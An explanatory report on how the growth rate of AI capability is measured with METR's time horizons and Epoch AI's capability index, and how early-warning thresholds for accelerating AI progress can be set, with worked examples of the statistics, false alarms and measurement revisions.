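# Measuring the Growth Rate of AI Capability and Setting Early-Warning Thresholds

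## What growth, acceleration and an alert threshold mean

Measuring the growth rate of AI capability means scoring AI models on what they can do and estimating how fast the best score rises as new models appear. The best score reached by a given date is called the frontier. Most monitors track the frontier because cheaper and weaker models come out all the time without changing the limit of what AI can do. An alert threshold is a growth rate, chosen in advance, at which whoever runs the monitor raises an alarm.

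Much of this work relies on measures from two organisations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from about 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that staff from another AI safety group set up in 2023 to evaluate leading models as an outside party. METR's best-known chart tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

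### Why anyone wants an alarm

The alarm is motivated by worry about a feedback loop, in which AI systems that speed up AI research might lead to better systems sooner, and those systems might speed up the research again. Laws, safety tests and security measures take months or years to put in place, so faster progress could leave less time to prepare. If the pace doubled, a capability that had been three years away would arrive in eighteen months. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study on METR's site, mentions economic models in which automating AI research reduces many years of progress to months. Epoch AI presents an early-warning signal as a way of "giving the world more time to respond".

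This is a concern about what could happen. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note labelled as rough, describes companies racing for fear of falling behind and regulators losing track. But it also says that very rapid software progress without extra computing power "may well never happen".

The evidence on whether the loop has begun is partial. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed AI assistance explained much of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check most of the basis for this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative,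 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the benchmark trends, arguing from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that performance on real tasks lags far behind performance on benchmarks and that the gap is widening.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in equal stretches of time. If it starts at y0 and doubles every T months, its value after t months is

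y = y0 · 2^(t/T).

With y0 = 1 hour and T = 7 months, a time horizon reaches 2 hours after 7 months, 4 hours after 14 and 8 hours after 21. The gains in hours keep growing (1, then 2, then 4) although nothing about the process has changed, and on an ordinary chart the curve seems to accelerate at every date. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides removes the bend:

log2 y = log2 y0 + t/T.

This is the equation of a straight line with a slope of 1/T doublings per month, so steady exponential growth is straight on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) takes points along the line on METR's chart to mean exponential progress, and a point above it to suggest faster-than-exponential progress.

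Setting t = 12 in the formula gives the yearly growth factor, 2^(12/T). A doubling time of 7 months gives a factor of about 3.3, a conversion that also appears in *METR Time Horizons*. A doubling time of 4 months gives a factor of 2^3, or 8.

Acceleration is a steepening of the line on the scale where steady progress is straight, and the acceleration factor is the new slope divided by the old one. Because the slope is 1/T, this equals the old doubling time divided by the new one. A twofold acceleration therefore halves the doubling time, for example from 7 months to 3.5, and squares the yearly growth factor, from 3.3 to nearly 11. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a possible acceleration in 2024, when the doubling time of METR's horizons may have fallen from 7 months to 4, and gets 7/4 = 1.75. Dividing the yearly growth factors instead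 (8 by 3.3) would give about 2.4 and overstate the acceleration.

The same arithmetic applies to quantities that shrink. Forethought considers an AI very dangerous if it cuts the time a company takes to halve its training-compute requirement from 12 months to 4. That is a threefold acceleration, and it means the requirement falls eightfold in a year instead of twofold.

For a capability index, the slope of the raw score, in points per year, can serve as the growth rate, with no need to take a logarithm first. In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier score rises roughly in a straight line over time and correlates strongly with the logarithm of the time horizon.

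### Thresholds on the level and on the rate

Suppose a regulator wants a warning when the frontier time horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week. Starting from 1 hour, that takes log2 40, or about 5.3, doublings, which is 37 months at a doubling time of 7 months and 19 months at 3.5. The regulator gets the warning in both cases, because ordinary exponential growth eventually crosses every level, so the crossing alone isn't evidence that the pace has changed. The regulator could check for a change by comparing the crossing date with one predicted in advance, but that would already be a test of the growth rate.

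A threshold on the rate, say an acceleration factor of 1.5, would catch the halved doubling time. It would never go off under steady growth, however capable the models became, so it would miss models that became dangerous at a constant pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy contains a rate threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve.

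Forethought proposes using both kinds. Its rate warning is triggered when a company makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in eighteen months or less, and AI is a plausible cause. For a company that used to halve its training requirement every year, that means an eightfold reduction in eighteen months, compared with about 2.8-fold at the old pace. The long span makes it less likely that a few lucky months will trigger the warning. If AI is very likely the cause, Forethought would accept one year's progress in six months as a trigger.

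Forethought's level warning goes off when AI can carry out many AI research tasks on its own, for instance five out of a set of ten. Forethought adds this warning in case progress accelerates so suddenly, with the pace rising from twofold to threefold, that the rate warning might come too late to help.

### The shapes a monitor must tell apart

A score can leave its old trend in several ways, some of which involve no lasting change in its growth rate. The examples below use invented numbers for an index read every three months, and every series is at 112 at the fourth reading.

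| Shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 | 124 | 128 |
| Level shift | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 124 | 128 | 132 |
| Slope change | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 128 | 136 | 144 |
| Continuous curvature | 100 | 103 | 107 | 112 | 118 | 125 | 133 | 142 |
| Levelling off | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 115 | 117 | 118 | 118 |

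A level shift is a one-time jump, here of 4 extra points, after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, here from 4 points per reading to 8. The breakpoint is the date at which the fitted line changes slope. With continuous curvature, each gain is slightly larger than the last, so there is no breakpoint. When progress levels off, the gains shrink towards zero.

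Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves on historical data. They include a single straight line, a line with one possible break, and two separate lines that allow both a jump in level and a change in slope. Others curve throughout, such as the quadratic y = a + bt + ct² and the hyperbola y = a + b/(t0 − t), which goes to infinity as the date approaches t0. An unchecked feedback loop could produce a curve with such an end date. If one year's worth of progress took 12 months, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, any amount of progress would fit into 24 months. Some limit would presumably stop this first, but people who fear the loop are looking for the early part of such a curve.

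None of Epoch's eight curves flattens towards a ceiling, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a reason to consider one that does. It models AI capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers have trained into it, and the resulting growth curve agrees qualitatively with METR's data. On this account, much of the recent growth came from reasoning, which may soon plateau, and exponential progress ends unless a new breakthrough takes over. In the table, the levelling-off curve is only 1 point below steady growth at the fifth reading, a gap too small for most monitors to detect.

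The harder problem at the fifth reading is the value of 120. The old trend predicted 116, and both the level shift and the slope change give 120. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* writes the two effects as separate terms:

Y = β0 + β1·t + β2·D + β3·(t − t_break)·D + error.

Here D is 0 before the break and 1 after it, β2 is the change in level and β3 is the change in slope. If the break is at the fourth reading and there has been only one reading since, the data determine only the sum β2 + β3 = 4. A jump of 4 with no change in slope fits perfectly and gives a forecast of 124 for the sixth reading. A slope increase of 4 with no jump, which is a twofold acceleration, fits equally well and gives 128. A jump of 8 with a slope decrease of 4, which means progress has stopped, also fits and gives 120.

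Within the series itself, only more readings can distinguish a level shift from a slope change. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* requires at least two measurements after the interruption, since one point cannot give a slope. Two may not be enough. At the sixth reading, the values predicted by a level shift and a slope change differ by 4 points, which is no more than the surprise that raised the question, and a measurement error of that size could still hide which change occurred. By the eighth reading, the predictions differ by 12 points.

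The example also assumed that the breakpoint, the date when the slope changed, was known. If the slope had changed later, halfway between the fourth reading of 114 and the fifth of 120, the acceleration would have been threefold instead of twofold, because the faster growth would have had only half a period to bring the score to 120.

Single data points have already made it hard to tell whether progress is accelerating. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice the figure for a model only two months older, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could yet say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Anthropic's next big release, Claude Mythos Preview, converted the jump in its ECI score into about 2.86 doublings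 of the time horizon in two months. If the jump reflects a new growth rate, the doubling time is 0.7 months, but a one-time level shift would have produced the same jump.

Curvature and a slope change take longer to distinguish. In the table, those two series never differ by more than 3 points. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations might be more continuous than the single break its simulations assumed. If so, an acceleration would have no exact start date.

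### False alarms, missed turning points and delay

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines a false alarm as declaring a change before it has occurred. For AI progress, a false alarm is an alert when the underlying rate has not changed. Measurement error or a level shift can cause one. A missed turning point is a real change in the rate that triggers no alert, or triggers one too late to act on. The detection delay is the time between the real change and the alert.

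Two simple rules produce all three when applied to the table. A hasty rule raises an alert when the latest gain is at least twice the average of all earlier gains. It detects the slope change at the fifth reading, three months after the fourth, because a gain of 8 follows three gains of 4. It also raises a false alarm at the fifth reading of the level shift.

A slower rule compares the average of the last two gains with the average of those before them, and also raises an alert at a ratio of 2. Under this rule, the level shift peaks at a ratio of 1.5 and raises no alert. However, the slope change triggers an alert later, at the sixth reading, after six months. At the doubled pace, six months brings as much progress as a year did at the old rate.

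Neither rule triggers an alert on the continuous curve. Its gains triple, from 3 points to 9, but the average of the earlier gains increases too, so the ratio rises slowly towards 2 without reaching it. A monitor designed to detect sharp breaks can therefore miss a gradual acceleration.

Every alert rule trades speed against reliability. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which a change occurs at sample 500 and the method detects it 60 samples later. Reacting faster would have meant a false alarm at sample 112. With daily samples, a 60-sample delay is two months. If each sample were a record-setting AI model and one appeared every two months, the delay would be ten years, so anyone monitoring the frontier has to decide from a handful of points. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's early hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six.

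It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether an alert came late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time.

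## Choosing what to measure: task length or a combined benchmark score

Anyone monitoring AI progress needs a measure that still works after several generations of models. A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of ability to last that long. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index are two ways to get a longer series of measurements.

### Why a single benchmark runs out

Benchmark scores usually run from 0 to 100%. Models that are far too weak for the test all score about 0, even if they differ in ability, and very good models all score close to 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that a benchmark can compare models only while their scores are in the middle, and that models improve so fast that they don't stay there long. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. Epoch AI reports that this tends to happen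 within one to three years.

Epoch AI's data on three mathematics tests show the pattern. GSM8K has school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has much harder ones. A dash means the data include no score.

| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
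| o1-mini | September 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

In March 2023, leading models were close to the maximum score on GSM8K but still near zero on OTIS Mock AIME. Someone tracking only OTIS Mock AIME would have seen almost no progress for fifteen months, then a jump of 40 points in less than three months, then a slowdown. Some of this change in pace was real, because o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But scores on a single benchmark follow a curve of this shape even when ability grows steadily.

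To see why, suppose that the score follows the logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here x is how far the model's ability lies above the difficulty of the test, so a model that exactly matches the test has x = 0 and scores 50%. If x starts at −4 and rises by 1 every six months, the readings are:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
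| x | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

The hasty rule from the previous section raises an alert when the latest gain is at least twice the average of earlier gains. It raises a false alert at the third reading, because the score rises by 7.2 points after a rise of 2.9 even though the pace hasn't changed. Near the top of the scale, the monitor can miss a real acceleration. If the pace doubled after the seventh reading, x would go from 2 to 4 in six months and the score from 88.1% to 98.2%. That gain of 10.1 points is smaller than the previous gain of 15.0, so the monitor would show a slowdown.

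An analyst can try to undo the curve by converting each score back to x, using x = ln(score / (1 − score)). This works in the middle of the range but magnifies small errors near the ends. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises x by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70, about 18 times as much. Near the top of the range, one lucky answer or one error in the answer key would therefore look like a large advance.

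A test whose questions vary widely in difficulty stays useful for longer, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that spreading the questions out leaves few at each level of ability, which makes the result noisy. Adding questions reduces the noise at every level, though someone has to write them and check the answers. The time horizon and the capability index both avoid this problem by combining many tasks, and they differ mainly in how they rate task difficulty.

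### Building the time horizon

The time horizon method measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for METR with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

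The researchers first timed people on the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. Most came from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience. For the main group of tasks, the researchers paid bonuses for success and speed, and got 286 usable times from about 460 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if two people succeed in 30 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes rather than the arithmetic mean of 75. The researchers estimated the length themselves for 21 tasks without a successful timed attempt, and set seven research engineering tasks at 8 hours each.

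Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, using a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer and see the results. Kwa and colleagues counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task gave partial marks, they set the pass mark at the level of human performance, so a half-finished solution to a hard task usually failed.

The third step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

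p = σ(β · (log2 h − log2 t)).

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. Fitting the curve to a model's successes and failures gives the values of h and β for that model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model tries six tasks eight times each, with these invented results:

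| Human time (minutes) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log2 of the time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Successes out of 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate on the fitted curve | 98% | 92% | 69% | 31% | 8% | 2% |

The best fit has β = 0.82 and log2 h = 5, so the 50% horizon is 2^5 = 32 minutes. The horizon is a point on the fitted curve, and none of the tasks takes that long. It falls between the 16-minute task, which the model usually completes, and the 64-minute task, which it usually fails.

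The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve equals 0.8, which happens when the expression inside σ equals ln 4, or about 1.39. That length is 1.39/0.82 ≈ 1.7 doublings shorter than 32 minutes, or about 10 minutes.

With so few tasks, one result can change the estimate substantially. If the model had completed the 64-minute task four times instead of twice, the 50% horizon would have been about 46 minutes. That is half a doubling higher, or three and a half months of progress at a doubling time of 7 months. METR's real set has far more tasks, but only a few are close to any one model's horizon.

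In Kwa and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. That difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to rely on a model for real work, but less for measuring the growth rate. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. The measured doubling times were 213 and 212 days. If newer models became more consistent, with a higher β, the 80% horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon.

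Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The estimate was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. They were more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all models' horizons together and leaves the slope much the same.

METR still uses this method with a larger set of tasks. Its January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, including 31 that take a human 8 hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

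### Building the capability index

The capability index works out both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is from the models' benchmark scores. It doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

Ho and colleagues use this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)).

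C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point and depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. They left out models with three or fewer scores because those have too little connection to the rest. They used the scores to estimate 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

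The researchers used least squares. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, calculates the scores these values predict, and adjusts the values to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The researchers also added a small penalty on large values to keep poorly measured quantities from becoming extreme. The calculation takes a few seconds.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because different sets of values predict the same results. Take a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2, and a model with a capability of 3. The expression inside σ is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. Adding 10 to both the capability and the difficulty still gives 2. So does doubling them and halving the slope, since 1 × (6 − 4) = 2. Without a further rule, two analysts with the same data could report growth of 0.5 and 1 unit a year and both be right.

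Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by using the WinoGrande benchmark as an anchor, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A capability of 0 then means a score of 50% on WinoGrande. A different anchor would change the units and the number of units gained per year, but it would hardly affect the acceleration factor, because the units cancel.

### Comparing two models through a third

The index can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X has taken only an easy test, model Z only a hard one, and model Y both. Each test has a slope of 1, and the easy test is the anchor, with a difficulty of 0.

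| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | – | 73% |

X scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 0. Y scores 88%, which is σ(2), so its capability is 2. On the hard test, Y scores 27%, which is σ(−1), so the test's difficulty is 3, 1 unit above Y's capability. Z scores 73% on it, which is σ(1), so Z's capability is 4, and Z is 4 units ahead of X.

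This calculation assumed that the hard test's slope was 1. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put the hard test at a difficulty of 2.5 and Z at a capability of 3. Y's scores fit either slope, so choosing between them requires another model that has taken both tests. If that model scored 95% on the easy test, its capability would be 3, and it should score 50% on the hard test if the slope is 1 but 73% if the slope is 2. The index therefore needs many models, at different levels of ability, that have taken more than one benchmark.

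In the data on the three mathematics tests, five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five score between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, near the top of one curve and the bottom of the other, where scores give the least information about capability. If these were the only tests, the difference in capability between the models of 2023 and those of 2025 would be very uncertain. The other benchmarks in the index reduce that uncertainty.

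The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it in these cases.

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which isn't quite true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. A specialised model can get a lower index score than its best results suggest, so a breakthrough confined to one field might barely raise the index.

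### How the public ECI works today

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this index, the ECI, on a more convenient scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and converts all other scores linearly. In Ho and colleagues' original units, the two models scored 1.81 and 2.65. That difference of 0.84 corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one original unit equals about 24 points.

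GPT-4 can be used as a rough check on the conversion. Its original capability of 1.60, which is 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, converts to an ECI of 125. Epoch AI's September 2026 data gave GPT-4 an ECI of 126, after many new benchmarks and models had been added. Small changes like this are normal because each update recalculates all the scores together.

The fitting method has also changed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. The published score is the average of that range, with a 90% interval around it. In place of the WinoGrande anchor, the fit requires the difficulties to add up to 0 and the slopes to multiply to 1. The scores are then converted to a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and the interval for any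 other model describes its position relative to them.

The new method also treats errors differently depending on where they occur. Least squares gives a miss of 5 percentage points the same weight at a score of 50% as at 95%. In the Bayesian version, the expected size of the random error is

2 · s_b · √(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the predicted score and s_b is the benchmark's error at a score of 50%. If s_b is 10 percentage points, the expected error at a score of 95% is only 4.4 points, so a 5-point miss there counts as more surprising.

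Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores before the fit. Random guessing gives 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch moves 25% to 0 and stretches the rest of the scale, which turns a score of 40% into 20%. It makes a similar correction at the top of the scale for benchmarks with known errors. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses the highest. A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI.

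Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, up from about 40 in the early version, and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on the companies' own reports for the other 14, most of which are older tests.

In a combined score, steep benchmarks measure capability more precisely but over a narrower range, while shallow ones connect models that are further apart. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model must gain about 13 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would cross this range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

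### How well the two measures agree

Because the index and the time horizon measure difficulty so differently, Ho and colleagues tested how well one predicts the other. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using a random 60% of the models that had both scores, then tested it on the remaining 40%. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so combining benchmarks improved the prediction. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a figure that high is easy to get by chance.

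The fitted relation is

horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58),

with the horizon in minutes. The table applies it to five models and sets the results beside METR's January 2026 estimates. The comparison is not a clean test, because Ho and colleagues fitted the relation to METR's earlier estimates of the horizons, and some of these models may have been in the fitting group.

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
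|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The formula ranks the models correctly and is within about 15% for GPT-5 and o3. It gives values well below the measured ones for the two Claude models, and less than half the measured value for Opus 4, so the conversion can be off by a full doubling for a single model. These low estimates fit the finding that Claude models are stronger at coding than their overall capability suggests, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

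The relation also converts one growth rate into the other. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 capability units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was roughly linear over time, and the formula did not force this result because it does not use release dates.

The main text of their paper equates 0.55 units a year with a doubling time of around 5 months for the time horizon, but a footnote gets about 4. The sum is short enough to redo:

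- In one year the exponent rises by 3.69 × 0.55 = 2.03.
- The horizon therefore grows by a factor of e^2.03, or 7.6.
- A factor of 7.6 is log2 7.6 = 2.93 doublings.
- The doubling time is 12/2.93 = 4.1 months.

The footnote is right. A doubling time of 5 months would require growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval, while the top of the interval gives 3.4 months. For models released since 2023, METR directly measured a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) on the January 2026 tasks and 165 days (5.4 months) on the older ones.

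A discrepancy of this size matters for an alarm. If an analyst took the text's figure of 5 months as the normal pace and later correctly calculated 4.1 months from the same growth in capability, the acceleration factor would be 5/4.1, or 1.22, even though growth had not sped up.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a simpler rule. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. The formula gives a similar figure of about 4.5 points per doubling.

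The R² of 0.85 is good evidence that the measures rank models in much the same way. It is weaker evidence that they would detect a change of pace together, because any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate, even if one speeds up months before the other. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% starting in October 2024. An alert set to trigger when growth reached 1.5 times its earlier rate would have triggered for the ECI but not for the time horizon.

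### Which measure suits a monitor

The time horizon is much easier to understand than an ECI score. A horizon of two hours means a model completes about half of the tasks in METR's set that take a skilled person two hours. An ECI of 150 has no such meaning on its own, though Epoch AI can translate it into expected scores on particular benchmarks, such as 72% on ARC-AGI. This is a strong reason to prefer the horizon for an alarm that goes off at a certain level of ability, because a regulator can discuss whether a 40-hour horizon is dangerous. The advantage is smaller for an alarm on the growth rate, because a doubling of the pace means the same thing whether the scale is in hours or ECI points.

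The index is clearly cheaper to produce than the task-length measure. If METR still runs each task eight times, testing one model requires more than 1,800 attempts, many of them long. Skilled people must also work through each new task to establish how long it takes, and timing three people on one 40-hour task would take 120 hours of professional work. The index mostly reuses existing scores. Epoch AI's costs are low partly because other people paid to build and run the benchmarks, and the index would get worse if they stopped.

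The index also covers a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, science questions, games, computer use and office work as well as software. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. METR's narrower focus could be an advantage if the worry is AI systems doing AI research, which consists largely of software work.

The difference in the number of models matters most for estimating a growth rate. METR's January 2026 version started with 14 models, 11 of which had set a record. The ECI has scores for 264 models, and its frontier series contains 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Some of these records were tiny improvements, such as the step from o3 to o3-pro, which was less than half a point and far inside the margin of error.

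Claude Opus 4.5 has both scores, and Epoch AI's has the narrower interval when both are converted to months of progress. METR's interval for the model's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is 2.1 doublings, or about nine months of progress at METR's recent pace. Epoch AI's interval runs from 148.0 to 152.7, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. This somewhat overstates the index's advantage, because Epoch AI reports 90% intervals, which are narrower than the 95% intervals METR uses. METR's interval also includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, whereas Epoch AI's leaves out uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

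New readings arrive more regularly for the ECI, although a model isn't included until it has enough usable scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure models some time after release and may skip some releases. Each late or missing record adds to the detection delay. If records come every two months and METR skips one, a rule that needs two readings after a change has to wait at least two months longer.

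These differences favour using the capability index as the main series for monitoring the growth rate, and the time horizon as a check and a way to explain the result to people outside the field. But the check is less independent than it was when Ho and colleagues compared the two measures. The index did not include METR's results then, but METR Time Horizons is now one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so a surprising result from METR can move both series. The effect is probably small for most models, but it could be larger for a new model with only a few benchmark scores. An analyst who wants a separate check can refit the index without METR's data, using the code that Ho and colleagues published.

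## Checking that the measure is not creating the trend

A measured growth rate can change because AI models start improving faster or slower, or because the way people measure them changes. An analyst can often tell which by changing one measurement choice at a time and recalculating the rate.

### Revised tasks and a corrected formula

In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with the current set of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or the human time estimate of 53 others. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 108.9 days to 88.6, so anyone comparing the two figures would have seen progress speed up by 23% when the task set changed.

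METR found that the new tasks lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones, though the models themselves hadn't changed. Its estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over the 29 months between those two models, the estimates doubled 4.7 times on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones.

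An alarm set at twice the long-run pace would have gone off on the new tasks but not on the old ones. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR carried over the old estimates for the three earliest models. Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times that pace on the old tasks and 2.2 times on the new ones. *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update.

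METR then corrected a mistake in its formula on 3 March. A penalty term had made every success curve slightly too flat, and for strong models a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reported that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

A 20% cut is 0.32 of a doubling. At 88.6 days per doubling, there are 6.9 doublings in 20 months. If the cut applies fully to the newest model and not at all to the oldest, about 6.55 doublings remain, and the doubling time rises to 93 days. The apparent acceleration from the revision then shrinks from a factor of 1.23 to 1.17. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because the original 109 days came from a formula with the same mistake.

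To avoid this kind of false alarm, an analyst should calculate the old pace and the new pace on a single version of the measure. That requires scores for the same models on both versions, and METR re-scored 14 of its 33 models. Because it had also switched to new testing software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. The scores did not shift in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. METR attributes only a small share of the revision to the software. Keeping dated copies of the series also helps analysts see whether an old reading has changed.

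### Errors in the length of long tasks

METR's own researchers estimated the length of most of the longest tasks. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

An error that affects all tasks equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. But suppose METR overestimates the length of tasks longer than 8 hours, and the ratio of estimated to true length grows by 10% with each doubling of the true length. Each real doubling then appears as a factor of 2.2, or 1.14 doublings, and growth seems to speed up by 14% once the frontier passes 8 hours. METR acknowledges in a note on the method's limits that errors in the long tasks could have distorted the acceleration measured in 2025.

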